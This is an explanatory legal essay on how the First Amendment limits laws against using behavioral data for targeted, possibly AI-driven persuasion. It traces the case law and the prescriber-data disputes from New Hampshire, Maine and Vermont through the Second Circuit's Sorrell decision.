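# Legal limits on using behavioral data to target AI-driven persuasion

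## The question and the tests American courts apply

Behavioral data are records of what a person has done, such as what they have prescribed, bought, watched, clicked or typed to a chatbot. Sellers have long paid for these records because they reveal a good deal about what a customer wants, which makes the customer easier to persuade. Artificial intelligence makes it cheaper to tailor persuasion to each customer, since a single system can read the records, write a separate message for each person and choose when to send it. Legislatures in the United States and Europe have passed laws to limit the practice. The American laws must satisfy the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech, because courts count advertising as speech. The legal question is whether a government may stop a seller from using what it knows about a customer to persuade that customer.

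### From record to message

Suppose a man buys antacids on his supermarket loyalty card every second Friday. The supermarket collects the purchase records and sells them to a data company, a firm that buys personal records, analyzes them and sells or leases the results. The data company combines his purchases with other records about him and builds a profile, inferring that he probably has chronic heartburn and tends to buy what doctors recommend. A drug maker leases the profile and adds him to its list of people to reach (targeting). Its software writes him an advertisement that opens with a doctor's advice (tailoring) and sends it to his phone at nine on Friday evening, when he has just eaten too much (timing).

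A legislature can regulate any step in this process. It could bar the supermarket from recording purchases unless the customer agrees (an opt-in rule), or only if the customer objects (an opt-out rule). It could let the supermarket keep the record but not sell it. It could bar the data company from guessing at illnesses from groceries, or bar the drug maker from using the purchases to decide who gets its advertisement, what it says or when it arrives. It could also regulate the advertisement instead of the data, by banning false claims or requiring the drug maker to tell the man why he received it.

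The closer a rule comes to the message, the more it looks like a rule about speech. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026), a survey of the case law for members of Congress, notes that some courts see no burden on speech in a limit that covers only collecting information. Such a limit faces rational basis review. An older report from the Service explains that a court applying this test asks only whether the rule is a rational way to address the problem, and adds that the line between speech and conduct can be hard to draw. A limit on using information that a company already holds is more likely to be struck down. The Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law of that sort in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) but did not settle how strict a test such laws must pass.

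### Why the First Amendment covers advertising

The First Amendment restrains governments, including state governments, so a newspaper that turns down an advertisement does not violate it. For a long time it also did not protect advertisers. In 1942 the Supreme Court upheld New York's ban on handing out commercial leaflets in the street and declared, almost in passing, that the Constitution did not restrain government regulation of "purely commercial advertising".

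The U.S. Supreme Court changed the rule in *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council, Inc.* (1976). Virginia treated advertising prescription drug prices as unprofessional conduct for pharmacists. Prices varied widely, and forty tablets of one antibiotic cost $2.59 at one Richmond pharmacy and $6.00 at another. Drug buyers sued, including a woman who needed medicine every day, but no pharmacist joined them. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the Court, held that the buyers could still sue because the right to advertise includes a right to receive the advertising.

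Virginia argued that price competition would ruin careful pharmacists. Customers would move from shop to shop for discounts, leaving nobody to keep track of their medicines, and pharmacists would become mere retailers. Blackmun answered that the state was protecting its citizens by keeping them ignorant, and called this approach "highly paternalistic". The alternative was to assume that people will recognize their own interests if they are well enough informed. Virginia could require high standards of its pharmacists or subsidize them, but it could not pursue the same goal by hiding lawful prices. Blackmun also thought consumers could care more about this information than about the day's politics, especially if they were poor, sick or old.

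From the start, the protection left states free to act against false or misleading advertising and offers of illegal transactions, and to set neutral rules on the time, place and manner of speech. Blackmun reasoned that advertising could bear more regulation than political speech because advertisers can usually check the truth of claims about their own products, and because the profit motive makes them hard to deter from speaking. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, foresaw that the reasoning would extend beyond prices to the active promotion of drugs, liquor and cigarettes.

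The message in that case was simple and would have been the same for every reader. The Court summed it up as "I will sell you the X prescription drug at the Y price". Blackmun's faith in the informed customer is easy to share on those facts, but it is less obviously right when a seller composes a message for one person from records that person has never seen. The Court had no reason to consider such a message in 1976.

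### Content, speaker and viewpoint

How strictly a court reviews a law that burdens speech depends mostly on how the law singles out that speech. A content-based law applies to speech because of its subject or message, such as a ban on e-mails about weight-loss drugs. A speaker-based law burdens some speakers and not others, such as one that lets newspapers, but not casinos, use their customers' habits to decide whom to write to. A law discriminates by viewpoint when it burdens one side of a debate, for example by letting health charities use purchase records to urge smokers to quit while forbidding tobacco companies to use the same records to persuade them to keep smoking.

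A content-based rule is presumptively unconstitutional unless it regulates advertising or one of a few historically unprotected categories of speech, such as fraud. A rule that singles out speakers is less suspect in itself. The Congressional Research Service reads the Supreme Court's cases to require heightened scrutiny, a loose term for any test stricter than rational basis review, when treating speakers differently threatens to suppress particular ideas. Privacy laws seldom mention ideas, but they contain many exemptions, and an exemption for one kind of user or message can make an ordinary data rule speaker-based or content-based.

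### The tests

Strict scrutiny is the hardest test for a law to pass. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, which usually means that no less restrictive measure would serve that interest. The Supreme Court applied this test to a federal law that confined sexually oriented cable programs to hours when children were unlikely to be watching. Although the law restricted only when the programs could air, strict scrutiny applied because the law singled out programs by their content. The Court held that a blanket ban cannot stand if a less restrictive measure would protect children.

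Content-neutral rules get intermediate scrutiny. The government must have an important or substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and the rule must not burden substantially more speech than necessary to serve that interest. It need not be the least restrictive option. The Supreme Court applied this test to federal rules requiring cable systems to carry local broadcast stations. Those rules were based on cable companies' control of the wire into the home and applied to nearly all of the companies.

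The U.S. Supreme Court set out a separate intermediate test for advertising in *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corp. v. Public Service Commission* (1980). In December 1973, during a fuel shortage, New York's utility regulator ordered electric companies to stop all advertising that promoted the use of electricity. The shortage eased, but in 1977 the regulator extended the ban to conserve energy. Central Hudson, a utility, challenged the ban, and the Court analyzed it in four steps.

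1. The advertisement must concern lawful activity and must not mislead. If it fails here, the government may ban it. Nobody accused Central Hudson of either fault.
2. The government must have a substantial interest. New York had two, saving energy and keeping electricity rates fair.
3. The rule must directly advance that interest. The Court found the connection between advertising and fair rates tenuous at best. The connection with energy use was direct, since the utility would hardly have fought the ban unless it expected advertising to raise sales.
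4. The rule must be no more extensive than necessary, and here New York lost. The ban covered advertisements for heat pumps and for electric heat as a backup to solar, which might save energy. Nor had the regulator shown that a narrower rule would fail, such as a duty to state how efficient a service is and what it costs.

Step three is awkward for companies that sell targeting, because a firm that tells clients its profiles raise sales has supplied much of the state's evidence that profiles affect what people buy. But evidence that a message works is far from enough to show that the state may stop it. Blackmun agreed that New York's ban was invalid but objected to the new test as too weak. In a separate opinion that Justice William Brennan joined, he argued that the state may never restrict truthful speech merely because of its likely effect on the public, though he accepted intermediate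 scrutiny for rules against misleading or coercive selling. On that view, the defender of a targeting rule has to name a harm other than successful persuasion, such as a loss of privacy or pressure on a person in distress.

It is not always clear whether a message counts as advertising. The Supreme Court has described commercial speech both as speech that does no more than propose a transaction and as expression related solely to the economic interests of speaker and audience. Lower courts sometimes look at whether the speaker concedes that the message is an advertisement, whether it refers to a specific product and whether the speaker has an economic motive. When commercial matter is inextricably intertwined with fully protected speech, as in some charitable fundraising, courts may treat the whole message as noncommercial and not apply the *Central Hudson* test. A chatbot's answer that mixes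 general advice with a paid recommendation would raise this problem.

Courts apply a more lenient test when the government makes a seller disclose facts. The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel of the Supreme Court of Ohio* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to represent women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. His advertisement said that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but not that they might still owe court costs, a distinction non-lawyers may not know. Ohio reprimanded him, and the Court upheld the reprimand to the extent that it rested on this omission. A state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a seller's terms if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. Lower courts have since had trouble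 applying the word "uncontroversial."

Ohio also banned illustrations in lawyers' advertisements, and Zauderer had printed a drawing of the device. The state argued that pictures play on the emotions and may work subconsciously, so nobody could prove that any one picture was manipulative, and only a complete ban would work. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument because Ohio had offered no evidence for it and because regulators could pursue deceptive pictures one at a time, as the Federal Trade Commission already did. A state that wants to ban personalized messages on the ground that they manipulate people without their noticing should expect the same demand for proof.

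### Challenging a law whole or in part

A company can challenge a law in two ways. An as-applied challenge claims that the law is invalid as the government uses it against one party or one kind of speech. If it succeeds, the rest of the law stands. A facial challenge claims that the law is invalid as written, and if it succeeds, the law cannot be enforced against anyone. Facial challenges are ordinarily very hard to win, because the challenger must show that the law has no valid application. Courts apply an easier test in speech cases, on the theory that an overly broad law deters people from protected speech. In those cases, the challenger must show that a substantial number of the law's applications are unconstitutional relative to its plainly legitimate ones.

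Trade associations have favored facial challenges to state internet laws, and for some years courts decided them largely by looking at the best-known services. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws in 2021 that limited how large platforms may remove, rank and label users' posts. Two industry groups brought facial challenges to both laws; one appeals court sided with them and the other with the state. The Supreme Court vacated both judgments because neither court had looked much beyond services like Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. A court must first determine everything the law covers, including direct messages if the law reaches them. It must then decide which of those applications violate the First Amendment, and finally weigh them against the constitutional applications.

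A trade group that wants an entire behavioral data law struck down before it takes effect has to build a record on every use the law covers, which could be a great deal of work. A statute that restricts the use of purchase records might cover a shop's e-mails, a lender's credit offers, a political campaign's leaflets and a data company's internal scoring, and whether the restriction is constitutional may differ for each. A single company that objects only to the law's effect on its own advertisements does not need a record on all of them.

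Challengers can avoid much of the counting by arguing that a law is entirely content-based, and so subject to strict scrutiny, if its definition of who is covered sorts businesses by the content they carry. The Congressional Research Service found lower courts divided over whether merely singling out social media makes a definition content-based. Courts have been more willing to accept the argument when a law expressly exempts sites because they carry news, sports or entertainment.

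## How prescribing records were used to sell drugs to doctors

Patients and insurers pay for prescription drugs, but doctors choose them, so drug companies direct much of their selling at doctors. Their main method is detailing, in which sales representatives called detailers visit doctors to persuade them to prescribe a product. *Following the Script* (Fugh-Berman and Ahari, 2007), written by a physician who studies drug marketing and a former detailer, reports that the American sales force grew from 38,000 in 1995 to 100,000 in 2005, about one detailer for every six physicians. By 2007, a detailer on the way to an appointment could often look up what the doctor had been prescribing.

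### From the pharmacy to the data company

Suppose that in 2007 a Vermont doctor prescribes a brand-name stomach medicine, and the patient takes the prescription to Rite Aid, a national pharmacy chain. The pharmacy has to know who wrote it, because federal law lets a pharmacist supply such a drug only on the order of a licensed prescriber. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011), Justice Anthony Kennedy noted that pharmacies receive the prescriber's identity both as a business routine and under federal law. A shopper can leave a loyalty card at home, but a doctor can't prescribe these drugs without being identified to the pharmacy.

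Judge Paul Barbadoro described how pharmacies and data companies handled prescribing records in *IMS v. Ayotte* (2007), which he decided in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire after a trial over the first state law to restrict the trade. For each prescription, the pharmacy kept the patient's name, the prescriber's identity, the drug, its dosage and quantity, and the date. Chains combined the records from all their stores. Data companies installed software on the pharmacies' computers that encrypted anything identifying a patient before the records left, but the doctor's identity stayed unencrypted. The software also gave each patient a number, so that a data company could follow the same unnamed person from one prescription to the next. The resulting records showed which doctor prescribed which drug, and courts and legislatures called them prescriber-identifying information.

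Vermont pharmacies' records were often sold in another state. In *IMS Health Incorporated v. Sorrell* (2009), the U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont described how a Vermont store would send its records to a parent company elsewhere, which then sold them. Rite Aid, based in Camp Hill, Pennsylvania, sold to IMS Health in Plymouth Meeting, Pennsylvania. The buyer learned the prescriber's name and address, what the patient received and where, and the patient's age and gender.

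IMS Health, founded in 1954, was the largest of the data companies. It bought records from about 100 suppliers, covering about 70 percent of the prescriptions that community pharmacies filled. Verispan, a rival about a tenth its size, had thirty to forty suppliers. Together they handled billions of prescription transactions a year. Both gave data at little or no cost to academic researchers and law enforcement agencies for uses such as tracking disease. But drug companies accounted for substantially all of IMS's revenue from 2003 to 2005 and about 95 percent of Verispan's sales of prescriber-identifying information.

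### Putting names to the numbers

Some pharmacy records identified the doctor only by a number, such as a state license number or one the pharmacy had made up. To match these numbers to doctors, data companies licensed the Physician Masterfile from the American Medical Association (AMA), the national doctors' organization. The file lists doctors' education, licenses, certifications and specialties. In 2007 it covered more than 800,000 active medical doctors and over 90 percent of osteopathic doctors, and it included doctors who had never joined the AMA. Data companies could use it to attach the correct name, address and specialty to each prescription.

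The AMA earned $44.5 million from its database products in 2005. It did not disclose how much of that came from data companies, according to American Medical News (2007), the association's own newspaper. The AMA therefore had a conflict of interest in representing doctors who objected to the trade, because it sold the data that linked prescribing records to individual doctors.

### What detailers did with the reports

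Data companies leased their reports to drug manufacturers under nondisclosure agreements. IMS, Verispan and Source Healthcare Analytics all forbade detailers to show the data to the doctors it described, so a Vermont doctor could roughly remember her own prescribing but would not see the data on the detailer's screen.

Companies usually began by scoring physicians from one to ten by how many prescriptions they wrote. High scorers received attention, grants and better presents, such as silk ties and golf bags, while sales representatives ignored doctors who prescribed little. Companies still pursued cardiologists and other specialists, who write relatively few prescriptions, because family doctors may renew those prescriptions for years.

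The number of prescriptions a doctor writes is only a rough guide to how easily they can be persuaded. An article in MM+M, a trade magazine for drug marketers, argued that doctors who prescribe little of a brand may respond to sales visits much more than heavy prescribers do. Another, in Pharmaceutical Executive, recommended plotting each doctor's prescriptions against the visits received, then sorting doctors into those who respond, those who don't, and those whom sales representatives have visited too rarely to tell. Consultants called doctors who used a little of every company's product "spreaders," those who gave most patients the same product "loyalists," and those who looked unpromising but would change after the right kind of marketing "hidden gems."

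Reports also showed how a doctor's prescribing changed over time, which helped companies choose whom to visit. Barbadoro found that companies looked for doctors who had recently changed what they prescribed, doctors who favored a competitor, and "early adopters" who had been quick to take up new drugs. A company with a new stomach medicine would want to visit the early adopters first. It would also want to quickly reach any doctor who had just stopped prescribing its older product, before the new habit settled.

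Once in the office, the detailer could use the same records to shape the pitch. If the doctor was prescribing a competing drug with a known side effect, the detailer might mention that the new drug did not have it. A Merck training guide told detailers to use each physician's market share report to plan how to turn those prescriptions "into Merck prescriptions". Detailers also added their own notes to the purchased data. They looked around the office for a tennis racquet or a family photograph, asked about it, and later typed the birthdays and hobbies into a database. *What Can We Learn from Medical Whistleblowers?* describes a roundtable at which Kathleen Slattery-Moschkau, a former detailer, said that her colleagues knew "to the dime" what doctors prescribed and also learned to pitch to personality types.

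After the visit, new pharmacy records showed whether the doctor's prescribing had changed. Companies used them to judge individual visits and whole campaigns, and adjusted their message for the next visit. Managers could also use the records to press their staff. In an e-mail that *The New York Times* published in 2006, one district manager set a goal of fifty or more prescriptions a week for each territory and urged detailers who fell short to hold doctors "accountable" for the samples, lunches and dinners they had accepted.

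### The effect of visits and the effect of data

Visits by drug company sales representatives, called detailers, may increase prescriptions, and records about individual doctors may make those visits increase them further. A law that restricts only the records can affect only this further increase, because detailers remain free to visit.

The evidence that sales visits affect prescribing is fairly strong. In *Responsiveness of Physician Prescription Behavior to Salesforce Effort*, Manchanda and Chintagunta (2004) studied quarterly records of how many prescriptions for one drug each doctor in a panel of US physicians wrote and how many sales visits each received. Their statistical model gave every doctor a separate curve. In simplified form, a doctor who receives *n* visits in a quarter writes about *a* + *bn* + *cn*² prescriptions, where *a* is the number the doctor would write with no visits,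 *b* is the initial effect of a visit and *c* is how that effect changes as visits accumulate. If *c* is negative, each further visit adds less than the one before, and prescriptions peak at −*b*/2*c* visits and then decline, perhaps because the doctor is tired of the sales representative.

Visits raised prescriptions on average. Free samples also raised them, although samples and visits partly substituted for each other. Additional visits had diminishing returns for two-thirds of the doctors, and in 15 percent of the quarters for those doctors, sales representatives visited so often that the extra visits reduced prescriptions. Manchanda and Chintagunta calculated that moving the surplus visits to doctors and quarters where they would raise prescriptions more would increase total prescriptions by 10 percent.

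That 10 percent is the more useful figure for judging the data, since a company needs each doctor's records to draw a curve for that doctor. Sales totals can be very misleading. In 1981 Parsons and Vanden Abeele used monthly sales from fourteen Belgian territories and found that the main effect of sales visits was negative, which Manchanda and Chintagunta suspected was a result of using totals. But Manchanda and Chintagunta calculated their 10 percent from a model of one drug, and no company tested it by moving the visits and comparing the results with those of a similar group of doctors.

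Studies of this kind are also hard to interpret because detailers do not visit doctors at random. If they already call most often on doctors they expect to respond, some of the apparent effect of a visit comes from the choice of doctor, and a model that ignores this can misjudge what better data would add. *Quantifying the benefits of individual-level targeting* (Dong, Manchanda and Chintagunta, 2009) addressed this problem by estimating what firms gain from targeting individual doctors when the firms already behave strategically. Any estimate of the records' value depends on the baseline. The gain may be large compared with sending detailers out without information about doctors, but it is likely to be smaller compared with using detailers who already know their territory.

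The drug industry's own behavior also suggests that prescribing records helped sell drugs. The Vermont trial judge relied on a 2004 IMS document that promised "big returns" and described a company that had used the data to raise its market share by 86 percent. A sales document naturally features the seller's best case, and this one does not show how much of the increase would have happened without the data. The judge gave more weight to the fact that drug companies kept buying the records, reasoning that they would not do so if the records did not help sell new drugs. This is persuasive evidence of an effect, but it gives little indication of its size. The legislature had also found that spending on direct marketing to doctors rose by over 275 percent as the data trade grew, though the trade may not have caused the rise.

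Nobody at the trial could properly measure how the data affected marketing. An economist who testified for the companies said he had been asked to study this and could not do it. A court had blocked New Hampshire's law too soon for a reliable evaluation, which the companies' own witnesses thought would take between almost a year and five years.

The companies told the court that the data mainly saved money by letting detailers concentrate on doctors likely to be interested. Without the records, they said, detailers would waste visits and drug prices might rise. The judge answered that nobody needs prescribing records to discover a doctor's specialty, and that detailers who could keep track of a doctor's birthday and favorite sports teams could keep track of that too. Fugh-Berman and Ahari thought personal details might matter more than prescribing preferences. These points weaken the case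 for restricting the data as well as the case for using it, because a ban on the records will not change many prescriptions if a detailer can learn nearly everything important by asking.

Some states paid for counter-detailing, in which visitors give doctors independent advice and often recommend cheaper drugs. A witness from one such program testified that it used data from the State of Pennsylvania to decide which physicians to talk to. Because these advisers had no brand to sell, their use of prescribing records suggests that the records helped at least with targeting.

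### Spying or service

Some prescribers felt pressured by the practice. A New Hampshire nurse practitioner told legislators that a detailer brought unrequested coffee to her office every Tuesday. Each week the detailer said the coffee would have to stop unless the nurse wrote two more prescriptions for the detailer's brand that day. The nurse prescribed the drug when it suited the patient, but often it did not. She thought the detailer knew exactly how many prescriptions she wrote each week for that drug and its competitors, and expected something in return for the coffee.

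Doctors' organizations raised similar objections. The Vermont Medical Society called marketing tailored with the data "an intrusion into the way physicians practice medicine" and worried that detailers could gain too much influence. Seddon Savage, president-elect of the New Hampshire Medical Society, told legislators that the state's law would deter marketing designed to manipulate individual physicians. Cindy Rosenwald, the legislator who sponsored the law, compared the practice to a detailer "peering over a doctor's shoulder", according to California Healthline's *New Hampshire Law on Use of Rx Data Overturned*.

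Other doctors welcomed the visits. There are about 8,000 prescription products, and the Vermont judge accepted that doctors often rely on detailers because they lack the time to keep up. Detailers also bring samples, which some doctors give to patients who cannot afford the drug. Justice Kennedy emphasized that "many listeners find detailing instructive" and described doctors who ask questions and receive further data afterwards. In a survey of 2,608 practicing physicians that Fugh-Berman and Ahari cite, 15 percent found detailers' information very useful and 59 percent somewhat useful, but only 9 percent thought it very accurate.

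Doubts about the accuracy of detailers' claims had some basis. A 1995 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* found that 11 percent of their statements to physicians contradicted information readily available to the detailers, and every error favored the drug being promoted. Prescribing records made selling more precise, but Barbadoro saw no evidence at trial that companies used them to spread false or misleading claims.

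The survey asked doctors about the information detailers bring, so it leaves open whether they wanted detailers to have their prescribing history. A doctor could value the visits and still dislike that, though a busy doctor may well prefer a detailer who talks about the drugs she uses. The Vermont judge thought the data made visits more influential but no more educational, since a detailer can hand over the same medical literature without it. That seems too strong, because knowing what a doctor prescribes helps a detailer decide which facts are relevant, though it also helps the detailer decide which to leave out.

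### The medical association's opt-out

In July 2006, just after New Hampshire passed its law, the AMA introduced the Prescribing Data Restriction Program. Doctors who opted out could keep most details of their prescribing from drug sales representatives and their immediate supervisors. IMS and Verispan required their customers to comply. The drug industry supported the program, which it considered less burdensome than a law like New Hampshire's.

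Enrolling did not stop anyone from collecting or selling the records. Drug companies still received them, and managers above the detailer's supervisor could see everything. Detailers could still see how much the doctor prescribed within a class of drugs, along with labels such as "early adopter", but they could no longer see brand-by-brand figures. Headquarters could therefore still use an enrolled doctor's full history to decide which doctors detailers should visit.

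About 7,500 physicians had enrolled in the AMA's program by early May 2007, less than 1 percent of the active medical doctors in the Masterfile. Jeremy Lazarus, an AMA officer, called the program a responsible way to address doctors' concerns because it gave them a choice. Low enrollment might mean that few doctors minded, that few had heard of the program, or that those who had did not think it worth the trouble. The Vermont judge suspected that many did not know about it. Only 23 percent of the state's physicians belonged to the AMA, one of the lowest rates in the country. Other prescribers, such as the New Hampshire nurse, might never use a program run by a doctors' association.

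## New Hampshire, Maine and Vermont restrict the records

The AMA's opt-out program hid some figures from detailers but let drug companies keep buying the records. New Hampshire went further with a law that took effect in June 2006, and Maine and Vermont passed similar laws in June 2007. All three tried to stop companies from using prescriber-identifying information to sell drugs, while leaving the records available to others, such as insurers and researchers. The laws differed in whom they covered and in how they treated doctors who expressed no preference.

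| | New Hampshire (2006) | Maine (2007) | Vermont (2007, amended 2008) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to obey | Pharmacies, insurers, pharmacy benefit managers, firms that transmit prescriptions, similar entities | Pharmacies, insurers, "prescription drug information intermediaries" | Pharmacies, insurers, self-insured employers, firms that transmit prescriptions, similar entities; also drug manufacturers and marketers |
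| What the law barred | Selling, licensing, transferring or using records for commercial purposes such as marketing | Selling, licensing, transferring or using records for marketing | Selling or licensing records; permitting their use for marketing; drug companies' own use for marketing |
| Default and doctor's choice | Barred, and the doctor could not consent | Allowed unless the doctor filed for confidentiality | Barred unless the doctor consented |
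| Exceptions | Reimbursement, formulary compliance, care management, utilization review, research | Only marketing was covered | New Hampshire's list, plus dispensing, patient education, law enforcement and data that identify no prescriber |

Formulary compliance means checking prescriptions against the list of drugs an insurer prefers, and utilization review means checking whether a patient needed the treatment.

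New Hampshire's legislators introduced their bill on January 4, 2006, and it was in force by June 30. They adopted no formal findings about the harm they hoped to prevent. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire noted that the penalties were severe, since a violation was a misdemeanor for a person and a felony for a company.

The default for doctors who filed nothing probably mattered more than the penalties. If Maine's doctors had been as slow to file as doctors nationally were to join the AMA's program, nearly all their records would have stayed on the market. The same inaction in Vermont would have taken nearly all doctors' records off the market.

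### Vermont's Act 80

Vermont's legislature gave far more reasons for its law than New Hampshire's did. *An Act Relating to Increasing Transparency of Prescription Drug Pricing and Information*, or Act 80, opened with thirty-one findings. The legislature found that Vermonters' spending on drugs and medical supplies had risen from about $280 million in 2000 to $524 million in 2005, the fastest growth of any category of health care. Newer drugs cost more and did not always work better, and some, such as the painkiller Vioxx, had proved dangerous. It also found that prescribers reasonably expected pharmacies to use a prescription only to fill it and get paid.

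The Vermont legislature also found that marketers' aims often clashed with the state's, and that doctors tended to hear only one side of the debate about medicines, because brand-name companies could afford expensive campaigns. It described a "massive imbalance in information presented to doctors". A state that limits advertising has to show a real harm, so the legislature had reason to record one. But it described the harm as drug companies winning an argument, which gave them good evidence that Vermont meant to weaken their side.

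In its first version, section 4631 of the Vermont code let pharmacies and insurers use the records for marketing only if the prescriber had consented and the marketer told the prescriber about the benefits, risks and costs of alternative drugs. The legislature rewrote the section in 2008, dropping the duty to describe alternatives and postponing the start to July 1, 2009. The Vermont General Assembly's *Confidentiality of prescription information*, the current text, still contains the three prohibitions of subsection (d):

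1. Pharmacies, insurers and similar entities may not sell, license or exchange for value records that identify a prescriber.
2. They may not permit anyone to use such records for marketing or promoting a prescription drug.
3. Drug manufacturers and marketers may not use the information for marketing or promoting a prescription drug.

None of the three prohibitions applies if the prescriber consents. The words "for marketing or promoting" come after the second prohibition, so it is somewhat unclear whether they also limit the first. The lower courts read them as limiting both, so a pharmacy could still sell records for other purposes. The ban on selling also did not cover giving records away.

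The consent clause required state licensing officials to ask prescribers for permission on license application and renewal forms. Prescribers could change their minds later. The state would publish a list of those who had agreed, and companies had to check it at least every six months. The attorney general could seek an injunction and a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation.

Act 80 also set up a program to counter drug company marketing by teaching prescribers about the effectiveness and cost of drugs and telling them which brand-name drugs had recently lost patent protection or soon would. Manufacturers funded it through a fee equal to 0.5 percent of what the state's public programs had spent on drugs the year before. The legislature started the program with $200,000 and set aside another $300,000 for vouchers for generic drug samples. By comparison, drug companies spent $10 million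 or more each year on marketing to Vermont prescribers. PhRMA, the industry's trade association, objected that its members had to pay for a message they opposed. The trial judge rejected the objection because the program was the government's own speech, and the companies did not appeal the point.

The legislators evidently expected a lawsuit, since they ordered the state auditor to report each year on the cost of litigation over the Act. The data companies sued on August 29, 2007, before any of the restrictions took effect.

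### A commodity like beef jerky

The companies won the first two cases. In April 2007 Judge Paul Barbadoro struck down New Hampshire's law under the *Central Hudson* test. He found that it restricted commercial speech without directly promoting the state's interests in privacy and lower costs, and that the state had other ways to pursue those interests. In December a federal judge in Maine blocked that state's law for similar reasons, even though it applied only to doctors who asked for its protection.

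The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Hampshire and Maine, reversed both decisions, beginning with New Hampshire's in *IMS Health, Inc. v. Ayotte* (2008). The majority held that New Hampshire had regulated conduct rather than speech. Data companies gathered, refined and sold a commodity, and it made no constitutional difference that their product was "information instead of, say, beef jerky", as quoted in JURIST's *First Circuit upholds prescription drug records restriction* (2008). According to a summary on the legal blog Trade Regulation Talk (2008), the majority reasoned that transfers of prescribing records, unlike price advertising, put no new information into the marketplace that might help buyers choose.

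If the law regulated only conduct, it needed only a rational basis, which the companies conceded it had. The majority added that it would also have upheld the law as a limit on commercial speech. Judge Bruce Selya readily found that controlling costs was a substantial interest, writing that "fiscal problems have caused entire civilizations to crumble". The state had no data showing that its law would save money, but he thought common sense was enough.

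The majority considered the law only as it affected data companies. Judge Kermit Lipez, who agreed with the result, thought it "self-evident" that collecting and selling the records was not protected speech. But he believed the law restricted the speech of drug companies, which used the records to prepare their sales pitches, and he upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny.

On August 4, 2010, the First Circuit ruled for Maine in *IMS Health Inc. v. Mills*. It repeated its reasons from *Ayotte* and added that Maine could protect prescribers who chose to avoid unwanted solicitations based on their own data, which the judges compared to a do-not-mail list. According to the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts' *First Circuit Keeps Prescription Drug Histories Private in Maine* (2010), the court also held that Maine could regulate what data companies did with its prescribers' records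 in other states. Maine had never put the law into practice because the trial judge's injunction stayed in place throughout the appeal. By the time of the ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court had declined to hear the New Hampshire case, American Medical News reported.

### Vermont wins at trial

Judge J. Garvan Murtha of the U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont heard five days of testimony in the summer of 2008 and upheld Vermont's law the following April. He rejected the comparison of the records to beef jerky. Vermont argued that it had restricted only the sale and use of records, but Murtha answered that a sale is disclosure for profit and that a limit on disclosure is a limit on speech. The state had described the records in its briefs as a tool for swaying doctors, so he concluded that the "whole point" of the section was to control what detailers told doctors.

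The law nevertheless passed the *Central Hudson* test. Murtha relied on Vermont's interests in public health and in controlling costs, and found it unnecessary to decide whether prescribers' privacy would have been enough. Meredith Rosenthal testified that Vermont would save $2 million if doctors wrote 1 percent fewer prescriptions for new patented drugs that had an adequate generic alternative. Her estimate does not show whether the law would cause such a drop. Murtha refused to hold the lack of direct evidence against the state, because the companies had caused it by suing early.

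The companies also accused Vermont of paternalism toward doctors, the same charge that had defeated Virginia's ban on advertising drug prices. Murtha replied that doctors already knew what they prescribed, and that any who wished to be "covertly influenced" could say so on the form.

In June 2009 he refused to suspend the law during the appeal. Three judges of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Vermont, also refused because they saw no clear or substantial likelihood that the companies would win. The law took effect on July 1.

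### The Second Circuit divides

Seventeen months later, a different panel of the Second Circuit ruled for the companies by two votes to one in *IMS Health Inc. v. Sorrell* (2010). Judge John Koeltl noted in the majority opinion that courts had long protected dry facts, including facts that were sold. The Supreme Court had recently warned judges against inventing new categories of unprotected speech, and he saw "information assets" as such a category. The legislature's findings made it even harder to call the law a regulation of trade, because they showed that it aimed to change the supply of information to doctors.

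Koeltl then applied the *Central Hudson* test and found Vermont's interest in privacy too speculative. A law meant to protect doctors' privacy might have stopped pharmacies from collecting the records, or allowed their use only in rare and compelling cases. Vermont's law let pharmacies keep collecting them and did not prevent a journalist from writing about a named doctor's prescriptions. The state also argued that marketing with the records undermined patients' trust in their doctors, but its expert on the subject had not studied what patients thought.

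Public health and cost were substantial interests, but Koeltl found that the law advanced them too indirectly. Without the records, detailers were supposed to become less persuasive, so doctors would prescribe fewer brand-name drugs, some of which were no better than the generics, and spending would fall. He also objected that Vermont was putting its "thumb on the scales of the marketplace of ideas" by removing truthful information because it was too effective.

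The law was also too broad, since it applied both to a breakthrough drug with no rival and to an expensive copy of an old one. Koeltl suggested that Vermont could wait to see the results of its education program, or require patients with Medicare drug coverage to try generic drugs first. The second suggestion is odd because Medicare is a federal program.

Vermont pointed out that it let doctors decide whether to allow the use of their records, much as a New York law the same court had upheld let homeowners refuse visits from real estate agents. Koeltl distinguished the two because New York's list stopped the unwanted visits themselves, while Vermont's form covered only the records. A doctor who withheld consent might still get visits from detailers, and any doctor could already refuse to see them.

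Judge Debra Ann Livingston dissented. She thought the majority should have started with the pharmacy, as the law did, rather than with a detailer who already held the records. Vermont required pharmacies to record who prescribed what, and its rules treated unauthorized release of information about practitioners as professional misconduct. In her view, the state could attach conditions to information it had required pharmacies to keep. The Supreme Court had let California restrict access to its police departments' records of arrested people. The majority distinguished that case because the government itself held those records, but Livingston thought this distinction would lead to strange results. Federal law forbids universities to hand out student records, and an outsider's First Amendment rights would depend on whether the university was public or private.

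Livingston's argument also has a wide reach, because governments require businesses to record wages, sales, accidents and much else. If a legal duty to keep a record let the state decide who may use it and for what, the state could control much of the information companies hold. Livingston did not go that far, and left open whether a state might violate the First Amendment by choosing who gets access on improper grounds.

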